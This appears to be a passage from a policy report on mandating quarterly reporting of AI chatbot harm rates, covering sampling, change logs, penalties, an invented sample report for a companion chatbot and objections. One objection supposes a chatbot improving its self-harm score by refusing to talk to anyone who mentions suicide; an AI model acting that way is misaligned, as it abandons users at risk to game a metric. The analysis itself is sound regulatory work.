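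A service with five million accounts would keep 5,000 histories. If 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, only seven or eight of the 5,000 would do so. The sample would be good for measuring ordinary use but far too small for studying self-harm. To study self-harm, the agency would use its study power to make the provider recruit consenting users from the flagged accounts, along with a comparison group.

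Some useful records contain no conversations. Sidhu and colleagues recommend a dated log of every change to the model, its safeguards and its access to tools. Providers could keep this log for many years with little risk to privacy, and researchers could use it to check whether a jump in the harm rate followed an update.

The study clause should set deadlines measured in weeks where the data already exist, and require the company to keep a model's logs if it retires the model during the study. The company would pay for the study, but the agency should choose the researchers. As Stein and colleagues point out, industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives.

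### New releases, open-weight models and deployers

A threshold based on the number of users creates a timing problem for the design duty, because nobody knows how popular a product will be until people can use it. For hosted services, the duty could begin 90 days after the service crosses the threshold, since the provider can change its own servers. For software that runs on customers' devices, the duty could cover every new release from a company that already has a covered service. A newcomer's first release would not be covered, which seems acceptable.

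A company could claim an exception by showing that recording was infeasible and proposing a substitute. Open-weight developers would often qualify, because users can remove any recording function. Hosts could then report the number of queries and users for the copies they run, and download sites could report the number of downloads. Download counts are a poor measure of exposure, though, because a single copy may serve a million people while many others are never used.

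Surveys could cover some of the private use that hosts can't see. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer its surveys, and a US agency could get a similar power. A survey of households would probably have to be voluntary. If 50 of 10,000 adults said they ran a model at home, the true share would probably be between 0.37% and 0.66%. That is a usable estimate of exposure, but 50 people are far too few to measure a rare harm.

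Deployers would report on their own services, naming the model and version behind each one, and would send the developer the same counts and reports of any serious incidents. Developers rarely promise to track downstream use. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft's and Nvidia's mentioned downstream attribution, meaning ways to trace a model or its outputs in other people's products. To avoid double counting, only the company that runs the user's account should report a conversation, and the host's total could be used as a check.

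### Publication, penalties and review

The agency should publish each service's rates with their margins of error. Bommasani and colleagues favour public disclosure in many cases because journalists, academics and the public often notice a technology's harms first. The sampled conversations and the details of safety classifiers should stay confidential, as should counts small enough to identify someone. The statute should set these rules before the first filing, and should let the agency share confidential data with state regulators, which NHTSA says it can't do with crash reports.

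A penalty tied to revenue would matter to companies of any size. At 5% of a day's revenue for each day of delay, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would owe about $1.4 million a day, and one with $5 million would owe $685. The penalties should apply to failing to count, filing late or filing false figures, but never to a high count. Penalizing high counts would give companies another reason not to look. A company should also be able to contest an order before penalties begin.

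Gailmard and colleagues suggest either regular reviews or sunset clauses, under which a duty expires unless lawmakers renew it. Reviews are better for this purpose because an expiry could interrupt the series of rates. The agency could reconsider its units and definitions every two years. When it changed one, companies would report counts under both the old and new versions for two quarters, so that nobody mistook a new definition for a change in safety.

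### A sample quarterly report

Larkspur is an invented companion chatbot. Its report uses an idea from Sidhu and colleagues' template for incident reports, in which the reporter marks certain answers as known, estimated or unknown.

| Item | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts used | 5 million | Known |
| Accounts of users under 18 | 600,000 | Estimated |
| Conversations | 200 million | Known |
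| Conversations flagged for suicidal intent | 240,000 | Known |
| Flagged conversations checked by reviewers | 1,000 | Known |
| Of those, correctly flagged | 700 | Known |
| Of those, with a reply encouraging self-harm | 21 | Known |
| Unflagged conversations checked by reviewers | 20,000 | Known |
| Of those, with suicidal intent that the tools missed | 2 | Known |
| Of those, with a reply encouraging self-harm | 0 | Known |
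| Injuries and deaths reported to the company | 3 | Known |
| All injuries and deaths linked to use | None given | Unknown |
| Changes to the flagging tools this quarter | None | Known |

Reviewers found a reply encouraging self-harm in 2.1% of the flagged conversations they checked. That rate suggests about 5,040 such conversations among all 240,000 flagged (95% range roughly 3,100 to 7,700), or about 25 per million conversations. The rate was 3% (21 of 700) among conversations in which the user actually expressed suicidal intent. This figure is more useful for judging how the chatbot treats people at risk.

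The unflagged conversations add much more uncertainty. Reviewers found no such replies in the 20,000 they checked, but by the 3/n rule there could still be up to about 30,000 among the nearly 200 million that the tools didn't flag. To lower that limit to 5,000, reviewers would have to check about 120,000 conversations a quarter. It would take less work to have the tools pick out borderline conversations and check more of those.

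### The minimum grant and the full one

A legislature unwilling to pass the whole statute could let the agency require only the usage counts that companies already have. For Larkspur, these would be the number of accounts and conversations, and perhaps the age estimate. The agency could then divide the number of complaints, lawsuits and incident reports from other sources by these totals. Larkspur's three reported injuries and deaths would give a rate of 0.015 per million conversations. That rate might be far too low, but it would at least account for the size of the service.

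If each quarterly form took 20 hours to complete, reporting would cost each company about $10,000 a year, at the roughly $125 an hour implied by NHTSA's estimate for its crash-reporting order. The FTC could probably collect the same totals now through annual special orders, so a statute would mainly make the reporting permanent and increase the penalties.

The full grant adds the duties to search, record and keep samples, along with the study and design powers. Only this version would give the agency the 21 conversations, the tools' error rates and a way to investigate what happened to users. If reviewers spent three minutes on each conversation, Larkspur's 21,000 checks would take 1,050 hours a quarter and cost about $525,000 a year. That is more than 50 times the cost of the minimum, before any spending on engineering, data security or studies. The full grant would also intrude on users'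 privacy, because strangers would read thousands of intimate conversations.

The minimum could start almost at once, but the full duties would have to wait until the agency had published definitions and hired people who could check the results.

### Could regulators get the data without a mandate?

**Licence conditions.** A regulator that licensed AI models could refuse to let a company operate until it agreed to report. But the United States has no general licensing system for AI models. *The Law of Stop* quotes a section of the June 2026 executive order that disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing of new models. Congress would have to set up a licensing system first, although it could require the reports directly with much less disruption. A regulator may also hesitate to withdraw a licence from a product that millions of people rely on, as FDA hesitated over duodenoscopes.

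Through procurement terms, a government could pay for the first counting tools and test the definitions on a small scale. These terms would give it no leverage over companion app developers, who have little to sell to government departments.

A statute could offer liability protection in return for data. Some governments already separate reporting from punishment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes Indian guidelines for a national incident database under which reporting carries no threat of penalty. This approach suits near misses and candid accounts of what went wrong, which companies might otherwise hide.

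Broad immunity would be a large concession to make for usage counts, which rarely incriminate anyone, and it could leave injured users without compensation. A narrower protection would stop the agency from penalising a company on the basis of an honest report but still let injured people sue and obtain the underlying evidence. Even then, a voluntary exchange of data for protection would mainly attract companies with little to hide, so it would work better as an addition to the mandate than as a replacement.

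### Objections

Gailmard and colleagues' system burdens companies less, because they bear the cost of reporting only when something goes wrong. Quarterly reports unavoidably cost money even in a quiet quarter, because calculating a rate requires counting the uneventful conversations too. The cost of the full duties is a good reason to limit them to widely used services and a short list of serious harms.

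A company could game its figures by splitting long conversations into several short ones, or by tuning its tools to miss difficult cases. Stein and colleagues warn that reporting misuse statistics may encourage companies to detect less. Fixed definitions would deal with the splitting. To catch the tuning, the agency could plant test conversations without telling the company which ones they were. If the company's tools flagged 320 out of 400, their sensitivity would be about 80%, give or take four percentage points. Real conversations may be harder to classify than planted ones, so the agency would still need the random samples.

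A harder problem is that a chatbot could improve its score by refusing to talk to anyone who mentioned suicide. The agency would need to count replies that ended a conversation without offering help, or the law might make some users less safe.

The requirement could entrench large firms, because checking 21,000 conversations costs about the same for a start-up as for OpenAI. At $525,000 a year, it would take more than a tenth of the revenue of a company earning $5 million. The user threshold would exempt the smallest firms, and the agency could require smaller samples from those just above it and give them free counting software. But smaller samples mean wider margins of error, and the exemption would leave out some risky apps. Special orders would partly address this, but they depend on somebody else reporting a problem to the agency.

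The strongest objection to the full grant is the lack of agency staff. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Incident reports can also be expensive to review. The California report cites an estimate that mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years.

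Quarterly figures take much less time to read than accounts of incidents. Thirty covered companies would file 120 reports a year, compared with the 9,574 responses that NHTSA expects under its crash order. A team of 20 people at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which Congress could raise through a fee based on use. The agency could also share the work of analysis with universities. Gailmard and colleagues describe a partnership called RADAR, in which academics found drug reactions that clinical trials and routine reports had missed.

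Studies, audits and planted tests would require more staff, with skills that governments struggle to recruit. If Congress granted those powers without funding their use, companies would pay to collect data that nobody analysed.
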